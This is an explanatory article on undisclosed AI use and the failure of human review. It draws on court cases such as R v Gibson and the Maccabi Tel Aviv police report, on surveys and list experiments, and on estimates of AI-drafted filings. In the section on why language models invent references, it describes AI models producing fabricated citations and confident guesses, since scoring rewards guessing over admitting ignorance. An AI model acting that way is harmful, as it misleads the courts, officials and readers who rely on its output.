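# Undisclosed AI use and the failure of human review

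## What hidden AI use is and what reviewers take for granted

Hidden AI use means having an AI system do part of a task and submitting the result without telling the person who must judge it. Students do it with essays, and lawyers do it with court filings. The teacher or judge then checks the work using habits formed when only people could write. Those habits depend on assumptions that hold fairly well for human authors but much less well for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot.

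An English criminal case from 2026 contains most of the elements of the problem. Victims of crime in England and Wales may make a victim personal statement, which the Crown Prosecution Service's *Joint Agency Guide to the Victim Personal Statement* describes as a chance to explain the impact of the crime "in their own words". Under the government's guidance, *Victim Personal Statement*, courts weigh the statement with the other evidence when they decide on a sentence. In *R v Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal decided on 22 September 2026, a police officer had produced such a statement with Copilot. According to *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, by the barristers Dolan and Hill (2026), the officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", written so that the offence would fall into the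 higher harm category for sentencing. In a further instruction, the officer quoted the sentencing guideline, gave the highest sentence as the goal, and asked for a text that would "make a judge or reader weep".

The prosecution relied on the statement at the sentencing hearing, and the offender, who had pleaded guilty to causing grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a blade and damaging property, received 44 months. The statement read like advocacy, and the sentencing judge seems to have noticed, relying only on a few facts that the victim had given in her interview, such as that the attacker wore a balaclava and that she feared he meant to kill her. The Court of Appeal concluded that the statement had not lengthened the sentence, so it rejected that ground of appeal. But it called the officer's use of AI deplorable and said that no criminal court should ever rely on a statement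 of this kind. The officer has left frontline duties and is under investigation. Others had tried similar things, and the head of the national police chiefs' AI centre said that several forces had been told to stop drafting court statements with AI, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence*.

As Dolan and Hill set it out, the law requires a witness statement to reflect the witness's own uninfluenced evidence and keep to fact, and the witness must read it (or hear it read) and sign it as true. Someone else can properly write it. Police officers often do so from what a witness tells them over the phone, and lawyers help with drafts. The fault here was that Copilot's text, though based on a real interview, had emphasis and emotion that Copilot generated to serve an aim the officer had set.

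### Terms

That makes it a case of delegation, which leaves the judgement or the substance to the AI. Assistance helps with work whose substance stays the person's own. If the officer had asked Copilot to fix the punctuation in a statement the victim had dictated, that would have been assistance. Delegation need not produce any text for others to read. The police watchdog for England and Wales is investigating a senior Derbyshire officer accused of using Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions*. Many cases are harder to classify, such as an outline that the AI proposed and a person filled in. A rough test is whether the person could defend the content without the tool.

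The signer is the person who submits work under their own name and answers for it. A reviewer is anyone whose job is to check another's work, such as a manager, judge, editor or teacher. A peer reviewer is an expert who assesses papers for a journal or conference. One person can be both signer and reviewer, as when a law-firm partner checks a junior's brief and then signs it. *Gibson* was unusual because the officer delegated the work but the statement was in the victim's name.

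A reviewer can learn how a piece of work was made from a disclosure, a certification or a provenance record. A disclosure is a statement by the signer that they used AI, with or without details of what it did. Dolan and Hill note that House of Lords committees have recently begun to ask for one with written evidence. A certification is a signed statement that a person has checked the work, whether or not AI played a part, so a signer can certify honestly without revealing that they used AI. A provenance record is evidence captured while the work was being made, such as an edit history, a log of the tool's use, signed metadata, or a watermark in the output. The officer's instructions to Copilot were close to a provenance record. A careful reader could tell that the finished statement was overwrought, but only the instructions showed that the officer had asked for it to be written that way.

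### Why a language model writes well and invents references

A language model learns from a huge body of text which words tend to follow which, and it writes by choosing one small piece of text after another according to those probabilities. It reproduces grammar, tone and the layout of a legal brief well because they recur throughout the training text, but it is less reliable on particular facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by considering how well a model could sort valid statements from invalid ones. A model can sort good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns, whereas birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. The paper proves that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would missort such statements. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear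 there only once, a newly trained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Later training should teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess with a one in ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point more, on average, than admitting ignorance. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title and added a university and a wrong year.

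Models can make the same kind of error with citations as with dissertation titles. A model can learn the form of a reference (surnames, year, journal, volume) as a pattern, but whether a particular paper exists is an isolated fact. The model may therefore produce a fabricated citation, a reference to a case or paper that does not exist. Web search helps by letting the model look the paper up, though Kalai and colleagues argue that their analysis also covers models that search. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) attributes a stronger theoretical result to Xu and colleagues, that no language model can avoid such errors on every possible input. This result does not establish how often the errors occur in practice, but they still occur. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), Denny, Hua and colleagues verified 3 invented references in the 2025 papers at one computing education conference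 and 17 in the 2026 papers. The rise may owe as much to wider use of AI as to the models themselves.

### Four assumptions of review

No reviewer checks everything. For example, a judge does not re-interview the witness, and a manager does not rebuild the spreadsheet. Reviewers infer the quality of what they cannot see from what they can see, and at least four assumptions make those inferences reasonable.

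One assumption reviewers make is that polish reflects effort. A manager who receives a clean ten-page memo supposes that the analyst spent days on it and reads it less carefully than a ragged one. This is a reasonable assumption with human authors, because good prose takes time and writers tend to notice gaps as they work. A language model, however, can produce polished prose in seconds even when the reasoning is poor. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training rewards a model more for a plausible invention than for admitting that it does not know. Length is also an unreliable sign of effort. Dolan and Hill complain of AI-written legal submissions that repeat one proposition in slightly different words and give every conceivable argument equal weight, leaving the reader to do the sorting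 that the author skipped.

Reviewers also expect the kinds of errors people make. A teacher marking a history essay looks for muddled dates and misspelt names, and takes a patch of bad spelling as a sign to read the surrounding argument more closely. Models seldom misspell anything, so that warning rarely comes. Their errors can also look more convincing than human ones. A tired student may give the wrong year for a real book, but will rarely invent a book and attribute it to a scholar who works in the field. Walters and Wilder, who tested models that are now old, found that invented references often joined real authors' names to fictitious titles, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026). *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that they also found the journal names were always genuine. *BibTeX Citation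 Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes a later count by Ansari of 100 faulty citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 66 were total fabrications, and all 100 had several details wrong at once. Recognising the author and the journal is normally enough to check a reference, and peer reviewers at another conference let references like these pass in 50 submissions, according to *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026).

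Some machine errors are strange enough to be obvious. In Utah, software that drafts police reports from body-camera recordings picked up a Disney film playing in the background and wrote that the officer had turned into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), which retells the story from local television news, calls this the safest error the technology can make. It contrasts the frog error with a hypothetical one, in which the draft says a suspect reached into his waistband when he had reached toward it. That false sentence looks normal and could justify a shooting.

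Reviewers probably rely most on the assumption that the signer has read and understands what they signed. An editor who finds a puzzling sentence writes "what do you mean here?" in the margin and expects the author to know. Because the author can answer for any line, the editor can test a few lines and trust the rest. If the author never took in the text, a good answer about one paragraph is no evidence that they understand the next. Courts depend heavily on this assumption, since judges don't have time to check everything a lawyer signs. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) describes an English prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case three times in the written record of a decision to keep prosecuting a child. Neither she nor the senior colleague who confirmed the decision can have read the judgment she cited. The barrister Lee's *100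 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists 100 suspected or confirmed false-citation cases in the United Kingdom.

Finally, reviewers assume that several opinions come from several minds. Suppose a manager sends a plan to three colleagues, all three reply that the budget looks sound, and the manager stops worrying about it. If each colleague, working alone, would miss a serious flaw 30 percent of the time and their judgements are independent, all three will miss it about 3 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If all three pasted the plan into the same chatbot and passed on its answer, the manager would in effect have one opinion, and the figure could be as high as 30 percent. The real figure will usually be somewhere in between, because colleagues influence each other anyway and a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Because of that variation, even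 disagreement among replies does not prove that different people thought about the question. When Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for a person's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Neighbouring problems

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much while knowing that it came from a machine. An officer who openly uses report-drafting software is exposed to it. SmarterArticles' *AI Writes the Police Report* (2026) describes how the software drafts a first-person narrative and the officer corrects it, fills in some blanks and signs it as a sworn account. Whether AI use is hidden depends on the reader. If nobody tells the court how the report was written, the AI use is hidden from the judge even though the officer knows about it.

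A sentencing in Arizona went wrong even though the use of AI was disclosed. The family of a man shot dead at a traffic light played the court an AI-generated video in which his likeness spoke words of forgiveness that his sister had imagined for him. It was probably a first in American courts, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. Brown (2026) reports in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* that the judge praised the video as genuine, treated the forgiveness as coming from the victim's heart, and imposed ten and a half years. On 30 September 2026 the state's Court of Appeals vacated the sentence and held that disclosing that the video was artificial did not cure the problem. The case is related to automation bias but is not a textbook instance, since the judge deferred to a likeness rather than to a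 machine's advice. It still counts against the view that knowing about AI use is enough, because the Arizona judge knew about the AI and believed too much, whereas the English judge in *Gibson* discounted an AI-written statement by reading it sceptically.

Undisclosed use can also be harmless. Hardly anyone tells a reader that they ran a spelling checker, and the reader loses almost nothing by not knowing, because the signer still wrote and understood the text, and its remaining mistakes are still a person's. Using a chatbot to smooth the English of someone writing in a second language has a slightly larger effect, because it makes polish a weaker sign of effort, but the reviewer's other assumptions still hold. Concealment starts to matter when a reviewer who knew about the AI use would have checked the work differently.

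### Four remedies and three questions

Proposals for dealing with hidden AI use fall into four groups. The first would require disclosure through court orders, journal policies or workplace rules. The second would make disclosure unnecessary by holding signers fully responsible for whatever they submit and perhaps requiring certification. The third would punish people caught by detectors, which are programs that estimate from a finished text whether an AI wrote it. Its weakness is the false positive rate, the share of rule-abiding work that a detector wrongly flags. The fourth would record how work was made, so that nobody has to guess whether AI was used or admit to using it.

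Much of the disagreement is about three factual questions: whether people disclose AI use when a rule requires it, whether disclosing it harms them, and whether reviewers catch more errors when they know about it. The case for compulsory disclosure requires that people comply, that disclosing does them little harm, and that reviewers catch more errors as a result. A disclosure penalty, meaning a loss of trust or standing from admitting AI use when the work itself is the same, weakens that case because only people who disclose honestly would suffer it. The case for doing without disclosure is strongest if knowing about AI use changes little about what reviewers find. Detection becomes more attractive as fewer people disclose voluntarily, provided that detectors are accurate enough to justify punishment. Provenance records do not depend on the honesty of the person who signs the work, but someone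 still has to read them. If informed reviewers catch no more errors than uninformed ones, the records will mostly help to assign blame afterwards.

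## How much AI use is hidden

The need for any of these remedies depends on how common hidden AI use is, which is hard to measure because often only the person hiding it knows. Researchers have two main methods. They can ask people directly whether they hide their AI use, usually in an anonymous survey, though some will not admit to it and others may answer inaccurately. They can also search thousands of documents at once for statistical traces of language models, without trying to identify individual users. This method does not rely on people's honesty, but it cannot separate hidden AI use from disclosed use.

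### Asking workers

In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. The respondents included 32,352 workers (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025, *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*). The researchers recruited from online panels meant to represent each country and collected answers between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They asked workers who used AI "At your work, how often have you…", followed by a list of behaviours, with answers ranging from never to very often.

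| "At your work, how often have you…" | Rarely | Sometimes or more often | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work" | 19% | 42% | 61% |
| "Presented AI-generated content as your own" | 16% | 39% | 55% |
| "Relied on AI output without evaluating the information" | 24% | 42% | 66% |
| "Made mistakes in your work due to AI" | 25% | 31% | 56% |

The headline figures are in the last column and include everyone who answered "rarely". Gillespie and colleagues also give a combined figure of 57% for "non-transparent" use. This is presumably an average, because 61% of workers did the first thing, so the share who did at least one of the first two can't be lower than that.

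The question sets no time limit, so a worker who once kept quiet about a chatbot-drafted email counts towards the 61%. It also does not separate delegation from assistance or ask whether anyone expected to be told. Only two in five employees said their employer had a policy on generative AI, which means much of this silence probably broke no rule. The figures are therefore larger than a strict count of hidden AI use would be. But Gillespie and colleagues warn that their figures may be too low, because even in an anonymous survey people shade their answers towards what others would approve of (social desirability bias). KPMG partly funded the research, but the university team ran it independently.

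An earlier and much smaller survey had almost the same result. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 people who used language models, or 62%, said they had at some time done so secretly. This figure also counts people who have ever done so, which gives little indication of how much of their work was affected.

The best-known sign of change over time comes from a yearly survey of American workers commissioned by WalkMe, which sells AI software to employers. The 2026 survey covered 2,037 workers. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. A sample of 2,000 has a margin of error of about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 16-point fall, provided that WalkMe drew both samples in the same way.

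WalkMe's explanation was that workers "are not becoming more deceptive; they are becoming more comfortable". Comfort could lower the figure in two quite different ways. A comfortable worker may simply tell her manager about the AI, in which case less is hidden. Or she may come to think of an AI-drafted memo as her own work. She can then truthfully answer that she has passed nothing off, although her manager still believes that she wrote it. (Comfort should also make people readier to confess in a survey, which would push the figure up.)

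Some evidence suggests that people do think of such work as theirs. Use.AI, a company that sells access to several AI models, polled 7,200 adults in the United States, Europe, the United Kingdom and Latin America. According to The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work*, 69% said that work belonged to them if they had supplied the instructions and approved the final version. While 46% said they would not disclose AI's part in work under their own name, 54% thought other people should. Use.AI has an interest in making AI use look normal and did not publish its sampling method, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But if many workers share this view of ownership, many who are asked about "passing off" AI work will not report use that their managers would call hidden.

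Other polls worded the question differently and got different results. Employment Hero, another vendor, found that one in three workers used AI without their employer's knowledge, according to HR Leader. The Next Web also cites a poll by ResumeBuilder, a careers site, in which nearly 63% had never told their managers that AI was doing part of their job. Ipsos polled more than 1,500 British workers for the Guardian, which sells no AI software. *Third of workers coy about revealing their use of AI, says survey* (Booth, 2025) reports that 33% did not discuss their AI use with their bosses. Not discussing AI use is much weaker than avoiding revealing it, since the boss may never have asked. Because of these differences in wording, the polls can't be compared to show a trend.

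### Asking indirectly

Shame is the most obvious reason to distrust direct answers. More than 40% of the people in Employment Hero's poll agreed that using AI feels like cheating. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of office workers, participants worried that colleagues might judge them if they admitted using AI, even when they could see that AI use was common. Social scientists have long had methods for getting round this reluctance, and several teams have now used them to study AI use.

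One way to estimate hidden AI use is to ask people about their peers. In *Underreporting of AI use*, which Ling, Kale and Imas presented in 2026, 338 university students answered the same questions about themselves and about other students. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use*. Imas said in the Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* that students typically answered that their peers used AI four to five days a week, while the most common answer for themselves was zero to one.

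The two figures should match if everyone is describing the same student body. Ling, Kale and Imas attribute the difference to social desirability bias, and most students in a second group they asked to explain it cited shame and fear of seeming incapable. But the public broadcaster KQED notes that students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI. A student may hear classmates joke about ChatGPT without hearing about those who wrote their essays alone. The true figure is probably between 60% and 90%, but this method can't determine where. It also counts all AI use, including use that the teacher allowed.

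The list experiment estimates hidden AI use without asking people to admit to it or guess about others. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. People in the first group see, say, three harmless statements and report only how many apply to them. People in the second group see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I have used AI to cheat", and also report only the number. If the first group averages 1.20 and the second 1.34, about 14% of the second group must have counted the sensitive statement, but the researchers cannot tell which people did.

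Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with undergraduates in Vietnam and found a rate of AI cheating almost three times as high as when they asked directly. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used it with people paid to complete surveys and other studies on the platform Prolific. When asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help with a Prolific study. The list experiment gave 14.2%, but chance could easily explain the difference.

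The method is noisy, because people's counts of the harmless statements vary too. Sehgal and colleagues gave the lists to nearly 2,000 workers and still got a range of 9.7% to 18.7%, wider than the 8.7% to 14.3% they got from asking 504 workers directly. Even so, these ranges rule out a threefold gap like the Vietnamese one. The wording may matter here as well, since Nguyen and Goto asked students about cheating, whereas the Prolific statement mentioned only using AI to help, whether or not the study allowed it.

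Sehgal and colleagues then observed workers' AI use, which almost nobody else has been able to do. They recruited 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, had donated their chat histories for earlier research, and agreed to share their Prolific records. The team matched the times of chats to the times of studies to see when a worker used ChatGPT in the middle of a task. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

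Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but they had used it for only 1% of their submissions. Nearly two thirds of those assisted submissions came from 21 people. Some chats included study instructions that explicitly banned AI, and in these cases workers almost certainly hid their use. Researchers had made a payment decision on 60 of the submissions from these cases, and they approved all 60.

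The 68% is hard to reconcile with the 14% from the list experiment. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly, so if the donors are typical of weekly users, at least 43% of all workers (0.63 × 0.68) should have used it on a study. People who donate their chat logs may not be typical, but forgetting could also explain part of the gap. The average donor had made about 1,750 submissions, and many may have forgotten asking a chatbot a single question two years earlier, or never thought of it as help. List experiments make it easier to report behavior people are ashamed of, but they don't correct for forgetting.

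The gap between 68% and 1% also matters for interpreting the workplace surveys. They measure the share of workers who have ever hidden AI use, but a reviewer needs to know how likely it is that a given document contains AI output. Gillespie and colleagues' 61% could reflect hidden use in a small or large fraction of office documents. The 1% doesn't apply to offices either, because most Prolific studies are short, the logs left out every chatbot except ChatGPT, and a worker ticking boxes for pay has less use for AI than an analyst writing a report.

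### Estimating from text

Text statistics measure the share of documents written with AI, which is closer to what a reviewer wants to know. They work because language models use certain words and sentence shapes more often than people do. Suppose a word appears in 1% of the abstracts (the summaries at the start of scientific papers) that people write unaided, and in 11% of those that a model writes. The first figure can come from papers published before ChatGPT existed, and the second from asking a model to write abstracts. A researcher then finds the word in 3% of this year's abstracts.

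If nobody had used AI, the figure would be 1%, and if everybody had, it would be 11%. The observed 3% lies two points along a ten-point scale:

AI share = (observed − human) / (AI − human) = (3 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 20%

The result can be checked with 1,000 abstracts. The 800 human ones would contain the word 8 times and the 200 AI ones 22 times, which makes 30, or 3%. In practice, researchers combine many words and other features, because any single word can become popular for reasons unrelated to AI.

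The method cannot prove that a particular author used AI. In the same example, people wrote 8 of the 30 abstracts that contain the word. An editor who treated the word as proof would be wrong about more than a quarter of the authors accused, and would miss 178 of the 200 who had used AI. The absence of the word lowers the chance that an abstract is AI-written only from 20% to 18%. These errors don't matter for the group as a whole, because the formula already allows for people who use the word and models that don't. However, a precise estimate requires a large group. With 1,000 abstracts, chance alone could move the estimate to anywhere between about 10% and 30%, while with 100,000 the range shrinks to between 19% and 21%.

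In a large collection, errors in the two reference figures are a bigger worry than chance. If people who read a lot of AI text pick up the word, and the rate in papers written without AI rises to 2%, the same observation implies an AI share of 11%. If authors edit their AI drafts so that the word survives in only 6% of them, it implies 40%. A 20% share also doesn't mean that AI did the thinking in a fifth of the papers, because using AI to help with the English can leave the same traces as having it do the thinking.

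### AI in court filings

Courts are well suited to this method because their archives hold many filings from before ChatGPT. *The New Pro Se* (2026) applies a version of it to complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in American federal courts. It combines measures of how much sentence length varies, how many words typical of AI appear, and how varied the vocabulary is, and it uses pre-ChatGPT filings to set the threshold for flagging a complaint. After ChatGPT's arrival, the net increase in flagged complaints was 9.8% overall and 13.9% among those that did not use a standard form. The paper treats this increase as a proxy for visible AI-style drafting and makes no claim about who used AI in any given case.

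A Stanford team has made the first estimate of AI use in state courts, which handle nearly all American cases. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, explains why ordinary detectors do poorly there. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and repeats stock passages, which gives a detector less evidence, and the makers of commercial detectors may never have trained them on it. When the team ran one detector on the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, it flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of them depending on the settings.

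To choose between such answers, the team needed filings that AI had certainly helped to write. They used filings in which judges had found fabricated citations, which the legal researcher Damien Charlotin collects in a public database, and added control filings for comparison. The team calibrated its method with nearly 1,000 filings containing fake citations, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). The researchers then estimated what share of new complaints looked more like these filings than like those from before ChatGPT. This method is similar to the word count, but uses a detector's score in place of a word.

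By this measure, signs of AI-assisted drafting in Santa Clara rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints examined in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives the same share for Santa Clara and San Francisco together, excluding debt collection cases. The rise was steepest among people without a lawyer. Focal News reports that the share of their complaints in Santa Clara with signs of AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, compared with about a third of the complaints that lawyers filed.

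The direction of this change is hard to doubt. The calibration makes the Stanford estimate much more reliable than a detector's raw output, and federal filing records, which don't depend on a detector, are consistent with it. *Pro Se Automation* finds that the share of federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers, excluding prisoners, stayed near 11% for years and then rose to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. This doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, but AI makes drafting easier, so it is an obvious candidate.

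The exact level is less certain. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports an estimate from the same federal research that one in five complaints contains AI-generated text, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors offer "a limited signal, not a verdict". The Stanford figures answer part of that objection, but the known AI filings all came from people caught submitting invented cases. A lawyer who checks every citation and rewrites the draft may produce a filing that looks quite different, and the method would tend to miss it. The team calls its estimates conservative, which seems right for careful users. The researchers also expect detection to get harder as developers train models to imitate human style.

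The figures also do not measure quality. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow who did not work on the study, told Focal News that using AI to draft a document "doesn't imply anything about quality". Dan Ho, who co-wrote the study, said that AI could improve the complaints of people who would otherwise have little access to legal knowledge.

The 72% also includes any disclosed use, because litigants who tell the court about the chatbot file the same kind of prose as those who don't. To find the rate of hidden use, someone would have to count the disclosures in the same set of filings and subtract them.

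## How review fails when the reviewer does not know about the AI

The best evidence of what happens when a judge or manager reads a filing without knowing it contains AI text comes from cases in which the AI use came out later. Estimates of how many filings contain AI text don't show this. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched the judgments published in England and Wales in 2026 and found at least 25 cases affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report on the search.

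This count includes only cases in which someone noticed the problem and a judge wrote about it in a published judgment, so it leaves out false citations that nobody spotted and cases that settled first. It may also include cases in which nobody hid anything, because it covers "other problems". Lee's count of 100 includes suspected cases and covers the whole United Kingdom, so the two figures don't conflict. Neither figure gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many invented cases went undetected.

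### What reviewers missed

In one of the 25 cases, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. In another, a junior solicitor researched a point of law with a chatbot and used its quotation from a statute that does not exist. The insolvency judge Mark Mullen examined the chat logs and found that the tool had produced "nonsense". Lawyers have always misquoted statutes and read too much into rulings. A reviewer who expects these errors checks whether the quotation supports the argument, but may not check whether the statute exists.

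The courts caught the errors that the Bureau counted, but doing so took up judges' time. AI can also disrupt a hearing without any false citation. *UK trial halts over witness' AI use, Court of Appeal judges flag* (So, 2026) reports that a trial stopped after the complainant turned out to have prepared for court with AI-generated documents. Cross-examination is meant to test a witness's own memory, which is hard to do if the witness has rehearsed from AI-generated text.

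Clients of consulting firms rely on the same assumptions as courts. In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. It had paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for the work. Officials accepted the report as the work of Deloitte's specialists and missed several invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem after publication because the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. Unlike the officials, he knew the colleague's work well enough to find the title odd. In a corrected version in October 2025, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o model but did not say that the model had caused the errors. Deloitte refunded part of its fee, and the department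 said that the recommendations were unchanged.

In the best-documented failure, a police report cited a football match that never took place. On 16 October 2025 Birmingham's safety advisory group, a council body that advises on safety at sports grounds, decided to bar fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa three weeks later. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. After heavy public criticism the group arranged to meet again on 24 October, and its chair asked the police for their evidence in writing. Their report said that Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom had been against West Ham United, in the group stage of the Europa Conference League, on 9 November 2023. An intelligence manager had got this claim from Copilot on 5 September and emailed it the same day to the silver commander, a senior officer planning the operation, who later wrote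 the report.

The claim gave an exact date and the stage of the competition, which made it look as if someone had looked the match up. The chair had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", and the group planned to use the report to reconsider the ban. But Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary at the time, found in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that some of the material had never passed through the force's intelligence structure. The officer who ran intelligence for the operation had no part in preparing the report. The group therefore treated the claim as police intelligence even though the police had not properly checked it.

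Other reviewers did no better. The elected police and crime commissioner, whose job is to hold the chief constable to account, told MPs on 1 December that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) points out that he quoted at length in the same session from a Dutch report that contradicted the intelligence.

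The MPs on that committee asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, where the West Ham match had come from. He said it came from "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On 6 January he told them "We do not use AI" and blamed the error on a Google search. The news site JOE reported that when the chair asked whether he meant Google's AI function, he replied that he had been told it was just a search. But someone in the force told Cooke's inspectors that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford then corrected his evidence in a letter.

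The Home Affairs Committee accepted that nobody had told Guildford about Copilot before he gave evidence and that he had not meant to mislead it, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He stepped down, and the police watchdog is investigating him and three others for gross misconduct, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The MPs had asked Guildford about the puzzling sentence he was responsible for, as an editor would, but this failed twice because he did not know how it had been written.

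The evidence does not show that Copilot caused the ban. Sky Sports says the invented match helped the police justify the decision, but the group did not receive that claim in writing until eight days after it had made the decision. Cooke found that the force's spoken briefings before the ban were mostly accurate, but noted that the commanders would have had the false claims in mind when they recommended the ban. Some AI-generated claims did arrive earlier. The MPs found that the force's 10 October letter to the group's chair drew partly on an AI search for its account of disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam.

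People also made errors, such as the report's figure of 5,000 Dutch officers policing the Amsterdam match, which Guildford later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200. Cooke's main explanation is confirmation bias, meaning that the force had formed a view of the fans and gave too much weight to whatever supported it. If someone had marked the West Ham match as coming from a chatbot, a colleague would probably have taken a minute to look it up, but that would not have corrected the number of Dutch officers.

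### The cost of not knowing what to check

When AI use is hidden, reviewers lose the ability to choose what to check. A simple model with made-up numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a full check takes 30 minutes and finds every error, while a skim takes almost no time and finds none. Each missed error takes 600 minutes to fix later. A full check is then worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 30/600, or 5%.

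Now suppose that 2% of human work contains an error, compared with 10% of AI work that its signer has not checked. Skimming a human item costs 0.02 × 600 = 12 minutes on average, and skimming an AI item costs 0.10 × 600 = 60 minutes. A reviewer who can tell them apart should skim the human work and check the AI work. If 40% of items are AI work, the average cost is

0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 12 = 19.2 minutes an item.

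A reviewer who cannot tell them apart faces an average error rate of 5.2%, just above the 5% threshold, and does best to check everything, at 30 minutes an item. For 100 items, the options look like this:

| What the reviewer does | Time spent checking | Errors missed, on average | Average cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skims everything | Almost none | 5.2 | 31.2 minutes |
| Checks everything | 50 hours | 0 | 30 minutes |
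| Checks AI work only, with accurate labels | 20 hours | 1.2 | 19.2 minutes |
| Checks labelled work only, when half of AI work carries a label | 10 hours | 3.2 | 25.2 minutes |

Without labels, the reviewer spends 30 hours checking the 60 human items and finds an average of 1.2 errors in them. This also burdens honest human authors, who wait in a 50-hour queue instead of a 20-hour one and answer queries they would not have received if others had disclosed their AI use.

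If the reviewer has only 20 hours, enough for 40 full checks, human authors may not wait any longer, but more errors get through. If the reviewer has to pick items at random, about 3.1 errors remain on average, compared with 1.2 if labels show which 40 items are AI work.

Labels are still useful when only some people disclose their AI use, but they can make reviewers trust unlabelled work too much. In the last row of the table, 20 of the 80 unlabelled items are undisclosed AI work. The average error rate across all 80 is 4%, low enough to make skimming them the better choice. The reviewer saves time overall but misses about two AI errors that checking everything would have caught.

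Naito (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Flow-by-Flow* that reviewers who cannot verify disclosures at scale must still treat every submission as possibly AI-generated. That conclusion is too strong for the numbers above, where partial disclosure cuts the average time per submission from 30 minutes to 25.2. It becomes right when errors do enough damage. If each missed error wasted 3,000 minutes, even human work with a 2% error rate would need a full check, and labels would save no time. Naito's argument is about fields where errors can do severe or irreversible harm, so the two results are compatible.

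The advice also depends on AI work having more errors. If the rates were the other way round, with 2% for AI and 10% for people, the reviewer should skim the AI work and check the human work. If both were below 5%, the reviewer would skim everything and the labels would change nothing. The relevant error rate is also that of the work as submitted. A lawyer who checks every citation in an AI draft may hand in something safer than a colleague's unaided work, and a label that says only "AI used" would send the reviewer to the wrong document. (Real checks also miss errors, and whether reviewers find more of them when they know about the AI is a question for experiments.)

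The model also assumes that the reviewer can always find another 30 minutes. Naito writes the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items submitted, L is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the total time the reviewers have. AI makes it easy to increase V. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. AI can also increase L by making documents longer. Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, told the Guardian that three pages from a lawyer can become "a rambling 60 pages from a commercial AI".

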